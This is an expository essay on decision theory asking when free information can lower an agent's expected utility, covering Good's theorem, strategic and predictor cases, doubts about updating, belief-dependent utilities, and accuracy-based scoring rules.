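Top gives Player 1 a payoff of 1 whatever Player 2 does. Bottom gives him 2 if she plays Left and 0 otherwise. Left gives Player 2 the same payoff in both states, while Middle and Right are gambles on which state is actual.

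Suppose neither player knows the state. If Player 1 plays Bottom, Left gives Player 2 a payoff of 2, while Middle and Right each give her 1.5 on average. If he plays Top, Left gives her 0.2, while the other two each average 0.15. She therefore does best to play Left whatever he does. Player 1 can work this out, so he plays Bottom and they get 2 each. Bottom and Left form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by switching alone.

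Now suppose Player 2 will learn the state for free before she moves, and Player 1 knows this but won't learn the state himself. In state 1, Right gives her more than Left: 3 rather than 2 if he plays Bottom, and 0.3 rather than 0.2 if he plays Top. In state 2, Middle is better than Left by the same margins. She will never play Left, so Bottom would give Player 1 nothing. He therefore plays Top, which gives him 1 and her 0.3.

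The information has reduced Player 2's payoff by 1.7 and Player 1's by half. SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of summer-school slides, says that both players prefer that Player 2 not learn the state. The result holds for other values of Osborne's variable quantity, because the most she can get when informed is 1.5.

Her loss comes entirely from Player 1's change of move. If his move were fixed, learning the state would raise her payoff, from 2 to 3 if he played Bottom and from 0.2 to 0.3 if he played Top. She would therefore welcome the information if she could get it in secret. She would also be worse off if Player 1 wrongly believed she had it, since he would play Top and she would get 0.2.

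L. J. Savage thought that free information can't hurt because, in words Wheeler quotes, "the person is free to ignore the observation". This freedom doesn't help Player 2. She could promise to play Left whatever she learned, but Player 1 has no reason to believe her, because once she knew the state she would do better by breaking the promise. If she could sign an enforceable contract to play Left, he would go back to Bottom and the information would not hurt her.

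Used-car dealers have a similar problem, which the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970. A dealer knows which cars are bad, and buyers know that he knows. Buyers fear paying a good car's price for a bad one, so they offer no more than a bad car is worth. Dealers have responded by certifying their cars and offering warranties, which give buyers some of the dealer's knowledge. Wheeler points out that making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also restore the market.

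Osborne held that extra information can make someone worse off only in a game. Wheeler calls this the received view and rejects it. Several kinds of counterexample involve no opponent who learns what the agent knows before moving.

### When someone has predicted whether the agent will look

In the Rain case, from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent must take either a black box or a white box. Before choosing, it can look out of the window for free to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor filled the boxes earlier. If she expected the agent to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected it not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent has credence 0.5 that she expected it to look, and the weather is unrelated to the money.

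Schwarz analyses the case with causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause and holds fixed anything the act can't affect, such as the contents of the boxes.

- If the agent doesn't look, it will take the white box. By its present credences, this has an expected payoff of 0.5 × $2 = $1.
- If the agent looks, it will become confident that the predictor expected it to, so it will take the black box. By its present credences, this has an expected payoff of 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

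Looking is therefore worth −$0.50. An agent that follows evidential decision theory also refuses to look. It evaluates an act by what it should expect given that it performs the act. If the predictor is never wrong, an agent that looks will find $1 in the black box and an agent that doesn't look will find $2 in the white box, so looking is worth −$1.

The causal agent changes boxes because it learns that it has looked, not because of what it learns about the weather. Good's proof assumes that each signal includes everything the agent learns from it, but "rain" and "no rain" leave out the fact that the agent looked. Schwarz instead blames the assumption that the probabilities of the possible answers don't depend causally on what the agent chooses. Looking out of a window has no effect on the rain, so this diagnosis works only if an "answer" includes the fact that the agent looked.

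Middle Knowledge, another of Schwarz's cases, shows that even a signal about where the money is can do harm. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw her do it offers the agent a note naming the box with the money, and the agent is 90% confident that the note is true. If the agent doesn't read the note, it can expect $1, because the money is in whichever box it is disposed to take. If it reads the note, it will follow the note's advice and can expect $0.90. A 90% reliable tip would normally be very useful to someone choosing blindly between two boxes, but here the agent's uninformed choice is better evidence of where the money is. Good's proof doesn't apply to this case because it assumes that choices are not evidence about the state.

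Newcomb Revelation is a variant of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. In the variant, the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor takes this into account. An evidential agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, because by then taking both is sure to yield $1,000 more. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. The agent should expect about $1,000 if it looks and about $1 million if it takes the opaque box unseen, so it refuses to look. A causal agent takes both boxes either way and has no such reason to refuse.

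This case also shows a flaw in the formula that Good's proof uses for the value of looking. Suppose the agent is sure that it will take only the opaque box, without looking. The agent is then nearly certain that the box is full. The formula averages over what the agent now expects to see, so it gives looking a value of nearly $1,001,000, although an agent that looked would almost certainly find the box empty.

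### When the agent doubts its own reasoning

An agent can also have reason to refuse a signal when nobody is predicting or responding to its behaviour. Skyrms's prisoner, who expects a mindworm to corrupt his updating, is an extreme example. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that even a small doubt about whether one will update correctly can be reason enough to refuse.

Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on heads or tails for the second toss, winning $1 if right and losing $2 if wrong, or decline to bet. She cares only about her expected winnings. Either bet has an expected payoff of −$0.50, so if she decides now, she will decline.

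Suppose Ann can see the first toss before deciding. If she updates by conditionalisation, she will still decline, because the tosses are independent, and the information will be worth nothing. But she gives some probability, ε, to committing the gambler's fallacy. If she does, she will have a credence of 0.9 that the next toss will differ from the first. A bet on the side she favours will then seem to be worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and she will take it. By her present credences, that bet is worth −$0.50. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, or −5 cents if ε is 10%.

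Even a useful signal can be worth refusing. In the first example, the first toss gives Ann no information about the second. Neth's second example uses a coin of unknown bias, so seeing one side come up should raise Ann's credence in that side to 2/3 for the next toss. She can decline to bet, make a moderate bet that wins or loses $1, or make a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10. If she updates correctly, she will make the moderate bet on the side that came up, which is then worth $0.33. If she overreacts, she will make the large bet, which is worth −$2 at a credence of 2/3. (Neth puts her overconfident credence at 0.9, but the two bets tie there. At 0.95, the large bet seems clearly better to her.) If she overreacts with probability ε, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative only if ε is more than 1/7, a fairly serious doubt.

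Ann doesn't make a mistake in either story. She may always update correctly and still doubt that she will. Neth argues that such doubts are reasonable, because whether someone's brain will update correctly is an empirical question. A stroke could prevent it, and psychologists have documented many ways people get it wrong. The same reasoning supports blind grading. A student's A on the last paper is some evidence about the quality of this one, but a teacher who expects to give it too much weight is better off not knowing whose paper it is.

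A subtler problem arises if an agent can't tell exactly what its evidence is. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye describes a clock with one hand and four unmarked positions, numbered 1 to 4 in a circle. A glance from a distance rules out only the position opposite the hand. If the hand is at 1, the agent is left with 4, 1 and 2, so its credence that the number is even rises to 2/3, even though the number is odd. A glance is misleading in the same way at every position. If the agent can bet on odd or even, winning $0.40 if it is right and losing $0.60 if it is wrong, it will decline both bets without a glance. After a glance, it will always make the wrong bet and lose $0.60. If it could tell which three positions its evidence left open, it could work out that the hand was at the middle one, but some philosophers hold that agents can't always tell what their evidence is.

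### Imprecise credences and attitudes to risk

The theorem also fails for some agents whose credences are ranges of probabilities. Bradley and Steele adapt the bet that wins 3 if a marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Someone has split ten black and ten white marbles between two urns, ten to each, but the agent doesn't know how many of each color are in either urn. A fair coin selects the urn. The probability of black is 0.5 however the marbles are split, so the bet is worth 1. Once the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. An agent that chooses the option with the best worst-case expected utility (gamma-maximin) will then decline the bet and get 0. It would therefore pay up to 1 beforehand to avoid learning which urn was selected.

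An agent with precise credences may also refuse information if it gives bad outcomes more weight than expected utility allows. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Expected utility uses the probability itself, and a cautious agent might use its square. Ye gives such an agent a choice between two lotteries:

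| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The agent values the first lottery at (1/2)² × 1 + (1/6)² × 1 = 0.28 and the second at −1 + (5/6)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 4 = 0.14, so it prefers the first. If it learns that state 3 is not actual, the values become 1.11 and 1.22, and it switches to the second. If it learns that state 3 is actual, both lotteries pay 0. Finding out whether state 3 is actual would therefore give it the second lottery's payoffs in every state, which it currently values less than the first's. An agent that maximises expected utility prefers the second lottery both before and after learning that state 3 is not actual, so finding out would not leave it worse off.

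Both lotteries pay 0 in state 3, yet the agent's preference between them depends on whether that state is still possible. This violates the independence condition of expected utility theory, under which a part that two lotteries share should not affect which one an agent prefers. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that any agent who violates independence will avoid information in some situation.

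### Whether refusing free evidence counts against a theory

Several decision theorists treat this as a reason to reject theories that violate independence. In *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, Sobel (1989) calls Wakker's paper an ingenious defence of independence. According to Neth, Buchak also regards the refusal of free information as a serious drawback of the risk-weighted theory. Neth quotes Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008), who considered a stricter requirement, that a theory should never require or even permit an agent to pay not to see free data. They knew of only one theory that met it, Bayesian decision theory with a single proper, countably additive prior, and they left open whether the requirement was reasonable.

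Neth thinks that permitting an agent to refuse free evidence is not enough to discredit a rival to expected utility theory, because expected utility theory permits it too. Ann maximises expected utility with a single, precise prior, and she would still pay not to see the first toss. Wheeler also concludes that free evidence is not always worth having, on the grounds that imprecise credences are sometimes reasonable.

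Neth's reply defeats the simple version of the objection, but Ann's case differs from the risk-weighted agent's. Ann wants to avoid a future choice she would recognise as a mistake. The risk-weighted agent expects to reason correctly by its own standards before and after looking, yet it still wants to prevent the choice it would make afterwards. It is harder to see why a theory of rational choice should put an agent in that position.

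Others take intermediate positions. Bradley and Steele keep imprecise credences but replace gamma-maximin with a rule that excludes an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the agent's range. They prove that this rule always permits an agent to accept free evidence, although it sometimes also permits paying to avoid it, and they argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better. Ye restricts the principle to agents that are certain to follow whichever plan looked best beforehand. A risk-weighted agent of this kind can look and still keep the first lottery, so it loses nothing by looking. However, it must sometimes choose an option that it no longer prefers.

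### Why these refusals don't show that ignorance is valued for itself

None of these agents has a utility function that counts knowledge for or against an outcome. Player 2, for example, is indifferent between getting 2 while knowing the state and getting 2 without knowing it. Knowledge is bad for these agents only instrumentally. In Osborne's game and the used-car market, it leads other people to act differently. In Rain, Middle Knowledge and the cases involving Ann, the clock, the urns and the lotteries, it leads, or might lead, the agent itself to choose something it now considers worse.

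Newcomb Revelation fits this description less well, since looking in the opaque box doesn't empty it. Under evidential decision theory, looking is still a poor means to $1 million, because the agent should expect the box to be empty if it looks. Under causal decision theory, looking doesn't make the agent worse off, so there is no negative value to classify.

Learning the murderer's name before reading a crime novel is different, because it can spoil the book even if the reader still reads it as planned. Someone who sees only that an agent refused free information can't tell which kind of reason it had. Offering the information again after every choice that might depend on it is over would help to tell the two apart, because an agent that valued its ignorance for itself would still refuse. Player 2, by contrast, wouldn't mind learning the state once both players had moved, and Ann wouldn't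 mind seeing the first toss once she had declined to bet.

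## Utility functions that depend on what the agent believes

A patient has a sealed envelope containing her test result for an inherited disease. Her credence that the result is clear is 0.6. If she leaves the envelope closed, she will find out in a year, when symptoms either appear or don't. The disease has no treatment and none of her plans depend on the result, so it is worth nothing to her as a means to anything else. But she may care a great deal about what she believes during that year.

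Suppose her utility is 100g + f(p). Here g is 1 if she is healthy and 0 if she isn't, p is her credence, during the year, that she is healthy, and f(p), the belief term, is some function of that credence. Because this utility depends on her beliefs, it violates the assumption in Good's proof that learning leaves the utility of each act in each state unchanged. The expected value of 100g is 60 whether or not she opens the envelope, because reading a result doesn't change her health. So only the belief term can give her a reason to open it or leave it closed.

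### Linear, convex and concave belief terms

If she opens the envelope, her credence will go to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4. The expected value of the belief term is then 0.6 × f(1) + 0.4 × f(0). If she leaves it closed, the belief term is f(0.6). The table gives the results for three simple functions.

| Belief term | Envelope closed | Envelope open | Value of the news |
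|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| p² | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| √p | 0.77 | 0.60 | −0.17 |

All three functions rise from 0 to 1, so with each she would rather be confident of good health than not. They differ in how much she gains or loses when her confidence changes. With p², good news adds 0.64 and bad news takes away 0.36. With √p, good news adds 0.23 and bad news takes away 0.77.

When the term is linear, no signal has value, because the prior is the average of the posteriors. She would like to be certain that she is healthy, but she can't expect evidence to make her more confident of it. When the term is convex, like p², Jensen's inequality implies, as it did for the value function, that no signal can lower the term's expected value. When the term is concave, like √p, the inequality is reversed and no signal can raise it.

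The belief term is also convex for the magazine reader who gains 5 from knowing how full the jar is. It is 5 when her credence is 0 or 1, and zero otherwise. Like terms that reward accuracy, hers has the same value for either answer, whereas the patient's is higher for one answer than for the other.

Some belief terms are neither convex nor concave, so the value of news depends on the prior and on the signal. Suppose the patient is at ease (f = 1) if she thinks she is at least as likely to be healthy as not, and miserable (f = 0) otherwise. If her credence that she is healthy is 0.6, she is already at ease, and opening the envelope lowers f by 0.4 on average. If her credence is 0.4, she is miserable, and opening it raises f by 0.4 on average. At that same credence, a less informative test would raise f by 0.8 on average if it gave definite bad news 20% of the time and otherwise raised her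 credence to exactly 0.5.

### When the news is useful as well

Now suppose there is a treatment that helps people who have the disease and harms people who don't, and that making the right choice about it is worth 10 more than making the wrong one. Without further information, the patient will decline it because she is probably healthy. As a means, the result is worth 4 to her, the same as full knowledge was worth to the agent at the two doors.

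If her belief term is 30√p, opening the envelope also lowers that term's expected value by 30 × 0.175, or about 5.2. The net change in her expected utility is about −1.2, so she refuses a result that would improve her treatment. She would open the envelope if the weight on √p were below about 23.

The total doesn't rise steadily with the quality of the information. Here are the figures for tests with the same error rates as the stagehands' tips:

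| Test | Value as a means | Change in the belief term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 60% of the time | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Correct 80% of the time | 2 | −0.79 | 1.21 |
| Always correct | 4 | −5.24 | −1.24 |

She refuses the weakest test because it is useless and slightly unpleasant. She accepts the 80% test because it is good enough to guide the treatment and a bad result would still leave her some hope. She refuses the perfect test because a bad result might leave her with no hope.

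Blackwell's theorem rules out this pattern for agents that value information only as a means, since the 80% test is a garbling of the perfect one. After the perfect test, the patient can still act as though she had received only the noisier result, but she can't make herself believe what she would have believed after it.

*Recursive utility and preferences for information* (Skiadas, 1998) mentions the same conflict in people who put off a visit to the doctor, seemingly against their own interest. Skiadas adds that the benefits of planning can outweigh the dislike of hearing bad news. A patient with a convex belief term has no such conflict. The sum of two convex functions is convex, so her liking for news adds to its practical value.

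### Early and late resolution of uncertainty

Economists arrived at utility functions like these by asking whether people care when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose everything you will ever consume is already fixed, but you don't know what it is. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) ask whether you would pay to find out now.

Skiadas explains why the ordinary theory can't represent a preference here, using an example that goes back to Duffie and Epstein. In lottery A, someone tosses a coin every day for ten years and pays out $100 after each head. Lottery B uses a single toss, and pays $100 every day if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Lottery C is the same as A, except that all the tosses happen today. Most people would agree that A is less risky than B. But an agent whose utility is a sum over days ranks all three equally, because on any given day each pays $100 with probability one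 half. A and C even give every series of payments the same probability, so they differ only in when the holder finds out what the payments will be.

*Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gives axioms for an agent that cares when uncertainty is resolved, and shows that no single utility function on the payoffs can represent such an agent's choices.

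The simplest version has two periods. Tomorrow's expected utility, given what the agent knows today, is x, and today's utility is h(x) for some function h. For example, if tomorrow will be worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, then x is 0.6 and today's utility is h(0.6).

- If the uncertainty resolves today, x will be either 1 or 0, so the agent expects 0.6 × h(1) + 0.4 × h(0).
- If it resolves tomorrow, x is 0.6 today, so the agent gets h(0.6).

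The patient has the same two options here, with h as the belief term. The agent prefers early resolution of uncertainty if h is convex and late resolution if h is concave. If h is linear, the agent is indifferent and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility.

In *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, Pope and Selten (2010) object that if an outcome is almost certain, it should hardly matter when the last doubt disappears. They prove that this requirement rules out any effect of timing if the utility of a risk that resolves at a given date is the average of the utilities its outcomes have for that date. They attribute this averaging property to Kreps and Porteus's theory. The two-period formula lacks it, however, because for late news it takes h of the average, not the average of h. With h(x) = x², early news is worth p(1 − p) more than late news, which is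 0.24 at p = 0.6 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The objection therefore doesn't succeed against the two-period formula, since timing hardly matters when the outcome is almost certain.

### Liking information and liking risk

Grant, Kajii and Polak (1998), in *Intrinsic Preference for Information*, distinguish valuing information for making contingent plans from valuing it intrinsically. They generalise Kreps and Porteus's model and rely on a geometric analogy between information and risk. A signal spreads an agent's credences around the prior, just as a fair gamble spreads the agent's wealth around its average. Someone who loves information likes the spread in credences in the same way that someone who loves risk likes the spread in wealth.

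An agent can be averse to risks that resolve late without being averse to risks that resolve early. Suppose the utility of money is its square root and h(x) = x². A coin toss will decide whether the agent receives £100 or nothing in a year's time. If the toss takes place in a year, the expected utility of the payment is 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as for a certain £25. If the toss takes place today, the value of h is either 100 or 0, with an average of 50, the same as for a certain £50. So the agent is averse to the risk if it resolves late and neutral about it if it resolves early. In the two-period model, preferring early news is the same thing as being less averse to risks that resolve early than to risks that resolve late.

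An agent that likes information for itself can welcome it every time without maximising expected utility, despite what Wakker's result about independence might suggest. Grant and colleagues construct such an agent. An earlier version of their paper, *Preference for Information* (Grant, Kajii and Polak, 1996), shows that in two well-known families of alternatives to expected utility, an information lover with smooth preferences can depart from Kreps and Porteus's model at no more than one stage. It also gives conditions under which an agent with an intrinsic liking for information prefers every more informative signal, whether or not the agent can act on what it learns. The patient with the 30√p term is an example of what can happen without that liking.

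A model of this kind may attribute a preference for early or late news to people without direct evidence that they have one. Lazrak (2004), in *Generalized Stochastic Differential Utility and Preference for Information*, explains that in the ordinary model one parameter governs both an agent's aversion to risk and its willingness to move consumption from one time to another. Economists adopted recursive models like Kreps and Porteus's largely to separate the two, and the separation helped them match American data on consumption and share returns. But the curvature that separates them also makes the agent prefer early or late news. Lazrak finds that in a wide class of these models attitudes to information are tied to attitudes to risk or ambiguity, so part of any prediction about share prices rests on an assumed attitude to information. A good fit to share prices is therefore weak evidence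 that investors value knowing things early.

### Hope and changes of plan

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, explicitly model agents' feelings about the future. In their two-period model, an agent's mental state depends on its consumption today and its uncertain prospects for tomorrow, and the agent maximises the expected utility of its mental states. Two agents with the same prospects may feel differently, one nervous and the other hopeful, so one may want news that the other avoids.

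Pope and Selten's example of hope is a $2 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million. The expected winnings are only $1. If the ticket's main benefit is the hope of winning, its owner may prefer the draw to happen as late as possible.

Caplin and Leahy show that feelings of anticipation can make an agent's plans inconsistent over time, as the ticket example shows. Suppose the buyer measures utility in dollars and values a week of hoping at $1.50. If she keeps the ticket until the draw, she comes out ahead by $1 + $1.50 − $2 = $0.50, so she buys it. Just before the draw, somebody offers her $1.20 for the ticket. She has already had her week of hope, and the ticket is now worth only $1 to her, so she sells. But if she had foreseen the sale, she could not have spent the week hoping to win, and she would have lost $0.80 by buying the ticket. She would therefore like to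 commit in advance to keeping it. An agent with ordinary expected utility does not have this problem, because it does not value hope itself.

### Paths of belief

So far, each agent's utility has depended on a single belief, held for one period. But *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) describes an anxious student who wants her exam grade as soon as possible, yet would rather wait for it than hear her mark on each question separately.

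Dillenberger isolates the second attitude by considering agents that don't care when they learn something as long as they learn it all at once. He connects a dislike of learning in instalments with a familiar pattern in choices between gambles. Most people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, even though the second pair is the first with each probability divided by four. Dillenberger proves that, given his other assumptions, an agent always prefers to learn everything at once if and only if its preferences meet a condition that allows this pattern and forbids the opposite one.

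The dislike can be extreme. For a broad class of these preferences, any gamble can be split into many stages, with the same final odds, so that the agent values it barely more than getting the worst prize for certain.

In *Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2020) let utility depend on the whole path of an agent's beliefs. A function v gives the utility of spending one period with a given chance of a final prize. A second function combines these utilities across periods, not necessarily by adding them.

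The theory distinguishes "curious" agents, who are never better off switching off the news, from "information seeking" agents, who always do at least as well with more information in every period. Information seeking is the stronger requirement. Gul and colleagues prove that both attitudes require v to be convex. An information-seeking agent must also add up periods using fixed weights, while a curious agent can give extra weight to the better stretches of a path.

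A curious agent may therefore prefer to wait. Suppose an agent has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1, v is linear, and the better half of the time on any path gets three-quarters of the weight.

- If it learns the result at once, it spends the whole time at 1 or the whole time at 0, for an average of 0.5.
- If it learns nothing until the end, it spends the whole time at 0.5.
- If it learns halfway through, a winning path is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 and a losing path is worth 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.375, for an average of 0.625.

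In a single period, a linear belief term would make news worthless. Here news has value because the agent enjoys its hopes while they last and discounts the later disappointment. When utility depends on a path of beliefs, the value of news depends on the rule for combining periods as well as the shape of v.

In a special case, which Gul and colleagues call peak-trough utility, the agent gives extra weight to the highest and lowest points on its path. Suppose three finalists for a job have equal chances. The firm can tell one of them, Maria, right away whether she has the job, or it can first tell her whether a particular rival has it. If the rival doesn't, her chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2 before she learns the outcome. The average peak of her credence is 0.61 with two steps and 0.56 with one. The average low point is the same either way. If v is linear and she gives the peak positive weight,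 she prefers two steps. If she gives it negative weight, she doesn't want to get her hopes up and prefers to hear right away. When an agent gives positive weight to both peaks and low points, good news makes it more eager for further news and bad news makes it less so, like an investor who checks a retirement account mainly after the market has gone up.

Gul and colleagues' theory also differs from Kreps and Porteus's in which beliefs count. In an example from Gul and colleagues, a patient has a genetic screening on 1 October and will get the result on the afternoon of the 15th. The screening works only for people with a certain enzyme in their blood, and she can be tested for the enzyme on the 8th or on the morning of the 15th. The enzyme test alone tells her whether the screening will work, but nothing about her health. In Gul and colleagues' theory she must be indifferent between the two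 dates, because only her beliefs about the final prize count. In Kreps and Porteus's theory she may prefer the earlier date, because their agents can value finding out early whether they will get information later. But if she is indifferent about when she has the enzyme test, Kreps and Porteus's theory requires her to be indifferent about getting both results early. This seems too strict, since someone might want an early diagnosis but have no interest in early news about whether the screening will work.

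### The crime novel

The Crime Novel case in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* looks like a simple example of someone who values ignorance. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she likes the suspense. Before choosing, she can read a free plot summary that names the villain, but this would spoil the novel and lead her to choose the biography. If the unspoiled novel is worth 10 to her, the biography 6 and the spoiled novel 3, the summary is worth 6 − 10 = −4.

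Good's theorem still doesn't apply if we treat reading the novel in ignorance and reading it with the answer as two different acts, as a commenter on the essay reasonably suggests. The proof also assumes that observing a signal leaves the available acts unchanged, but reading the summary takes away her option of reading the novel in ignorance.

Like a reader who hates to learn the murderer's name on the tenth page, the agent values her ignorance only if she has the novel, in which case it is worth 7.

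To see whether she values her ignorance for itself even then, suppose she reads the novel knowing who the villain is and feels all the suspense anyway, as people sometimes do with a favourite book. If that reading is worth 10 to her, ignorance mattered only because suspense usually depends on it. The essay says she likes the suspense, which fits this answer. But another reader might still find something missing, because she wanted to work out who the villain was herself. For her, ignorance at the start is part of the activity, since nobody can work out what they already know. It isn't a separate means to the activity, as penicillin is to recovery. Even so, she values the working out and would gain nothing from ignorance alone.

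A simple belief term doesn't capture either reader. With two suspects, 40p(1 − p) is highest when each is equally likely to be guilty and falls to zero when she is certain. It is concave, so it correctly predicts that she will refuse the summary. But it also predicts that she will tear out the last page and cover her ears when somebody names the villain of a book she has decided not to read. We could say that she values ignorance for itself only if those last two predictions were true. A utility function over paths does better, because it can reward a long period of doubt followed by an answer. Gul and colleagues mention a related theory by Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, in which agents get utility from changes in their beliefs because they desire suspense and surprise.

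### Knowledge, or the feelings it causes

Economists call the attitudes in these models "intrinsic", but they mostly mean that the attitude remains when information can't improve any choice. This is broader than intrinsic value. If a patient wants a result only to end her anxiety, her interest is intrinsic in Lazrak's sense because it doesn't depend on planning, but she still wants the result as a means to feeling calm.

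Much of the literature supports reading the models as accounts of feelings. Caplin and Leahy build mental states into their theory. Lazrak's examples are an anxious woman who wants a prenatal diagnosis and an optimist who would rather stay hopeful than risk sad news. Gul and colleagues also describe utility as coming from anticipatory feelings when they compare their model with others. The lottery example gives hope as the player's reason for buying the ticket, so it would be odd to say that she values a credence of one in a million for its own sake.

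The formal models support a different reading. Gul and colleagues state their axioms in terms of prospects, not mental states, and Kreps and Porteus's agent needs only a preference about when uncertainty resolves. Mathematically, an agent with no feelings can have a belief term of p². If that term is its whole utility function, changing its credence while holding everything else fixed changes its utility, so the credence has value in itself.

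These two readings lead to different choices when something breaks the link between belief and feeling. Take the patient whose result is worth 4 as a means and who loses 5.2 from the belief term if she opens the envelope. Suppose a tranquilliser would keep her equally calm through the year whatever she learned, without affecting her credences. If the 30√p stood for her feelings, she would now open the envelope and gain 4, but if it stood for the credence itself, she would still refuse. Until such a case arises, both kinds of patient make the same choices, so we can't tell from those choices which kind we have. With people, it is also hard to be sure that a drug has changed only the feeling.

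Neither of the patient's belief terms rewards knowledge. Suppose a pill would make her certain that she was healthy, whatever the truth. It would raise p² from 0.36 to 1 and √p from 0.77 to 1, so she would take it under either term if she had no treatment to decide about. She seeks evidence under the p² term and avoids it under the √p term, but under both she would rather be wrongly certain that she is healthy than have accurate doubts.

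## Utility functions that reward accuracy or learning

The patient's belief terms reward optimism, but other utility functions reward an agent for being right or for finding things out. Epistemologists have mostly studied functions that reward accuracy, and AI theorists have studied those that reward learning. An agent with one of these functions and no other goal wants accurate beliefs or new information for their own sake, and it values money, tools and even survival only as means to those ends.

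### Scoring a credence for accuracy

Suppose the agent at the two doors no longer cares about winning the prize and wants only an accurate credence about where it is. Its utility then comes from an epistemic utility function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes as taking a state of the world and a state of belief and returning the purely epistemic value of being in that state of belief. A common choice uses the Brier score. If t is 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, a credence of c in that claim has accuracy

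A(c, t) = 1 − (t − c)².

A credence of 1 in a true claim scores 1, a credence of 1 in a false claim scores 0, and a credence of 0.5 scores 0.75 either way. The agent's credence in the left door is 0.6, so its accuracy is 0.84 if the prize is on the left and 0.64 if it is on the right. Its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76.

This agent would refuse a pill that made it certain of the left door. By its present credences, certainty would score 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, for an average of only 0.6. In general, an agent whose credence is p expects a credence of c to score

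1 − p(1 − p) − (p − c)².

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero only when c = p. An agent therefore expects her own credence, whatever it is, to score better than any other. A measure of accuracy with this property is a strictly proper scoring rule.

*Learning and Value Change* (Gallow, 2019) compares several natural measures of accuracy and finds that a logarithmic measure is strictly proper but the plain distance between credence and truth is not. If accuracy were 1 − |t − c|, the agent at the doors would expect an accuracy of 0.52 from its own credence and 0.6 from certainty, so it would take the pill.

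Gallow also presents an argument against such measures from the philosopher Graham Oddie. For any set of probabilities, some possible evidence would make it permissible to hold them. If an agent expects other credences to be at least as valuable as its own, it may adopt them without new evidence. But nobody may change their credences without new evidence. So no agent should expect other credences to be as valuable as its own, which means that epistemic value must be strictly proper. This argument is about rational belief, so it does not apply to the patient's √p, which is not meant to measure accuracy.

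An agent with credences in many claims can add up its scores. Gallow points out that the sum has to include every claim the agent has an opinion about. If it covered only the basic possibilities (prize on the left, prize on the right), an agent could be certain that the prize was both on the left and on the right without any penalty.

### Why free learning never lowers expected accuracy

Learning where the prize is raises the agent's expected accuracy from 0.76 to 1, so full knowledge is worth 0.24. The 80% tip leaves it with a credence of either 0.86, where its expected accuracy is 0.878, or 0.27, where it is 0.802. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.844, so the tip is worth about 0.084. The 60% tip, which was worthless to the agent that wanted the prize, raises expected accuracy to 0.769 and is worth about 0.009.

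No free signal can have negative value for this agent. The proof works for any strictly proper rule and any number of states. Let p be the prior credences, qₑ the posterior credences after signal e, and A(c, s) the accuracy of credences c in state s.

1. After signal e, the posterior expects itself to be at least as accurate as the prior: Σₛ qₑ(s) A(qₑ, s) ≥ Σₛ qₑ(s) A(p, s). The two sides are equal only if the signal changed nothing.
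2. Multiply both sides by P(e) and add over the signals. The left side becomes the accuracy the agent expects if it observes the signal.
3. The prior is the average of the posteriors, so the right side becomes Σₛ p(s) A(p, s), the accuracy the agent expects without the signal.

This is Good's proof with credences in place of acts. The agent can adjust its credence by any amount, as Ramsey's cook can adjust the heat, so every signal that might change its credence has positive value. Pruss (2026), in *More on strong open-mindedness*, calls proper scoring rules "open-minded" because an agent who follows them never has to reject free information.

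For the Brier form, the expected gain is the average of (q − p)², where q is the posterior. The 80% tip moves the agent's credence by 0.257 with probability 0.56 and by 0.327 with probability 0.44, so the expected gain is 0.084.

As with the prize, a particular signal can still lower accuracy. If the prize is on the left and the 80% stagehand says "right", the agent's accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.47. Doubts about whether an agent will update correctly also matter here, since Ann could expect to lose 0.16 in accuracy if she committed the gambler's fallacy.

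### Myrvold's theorem

Good's theorem leaves out any value that knowledge has in itself. Myrvold (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning*, proves a similar result that includes this value.

Philosophers of science had often attached cognitive value to accepting a hypothesis. Myrvold argues that a state of belief can also have cognitive value. When the 80% tip raises an agent's credence from 0.6 to 0.86, the agent may prefer its new state to the old one even if it has accepted nothing.

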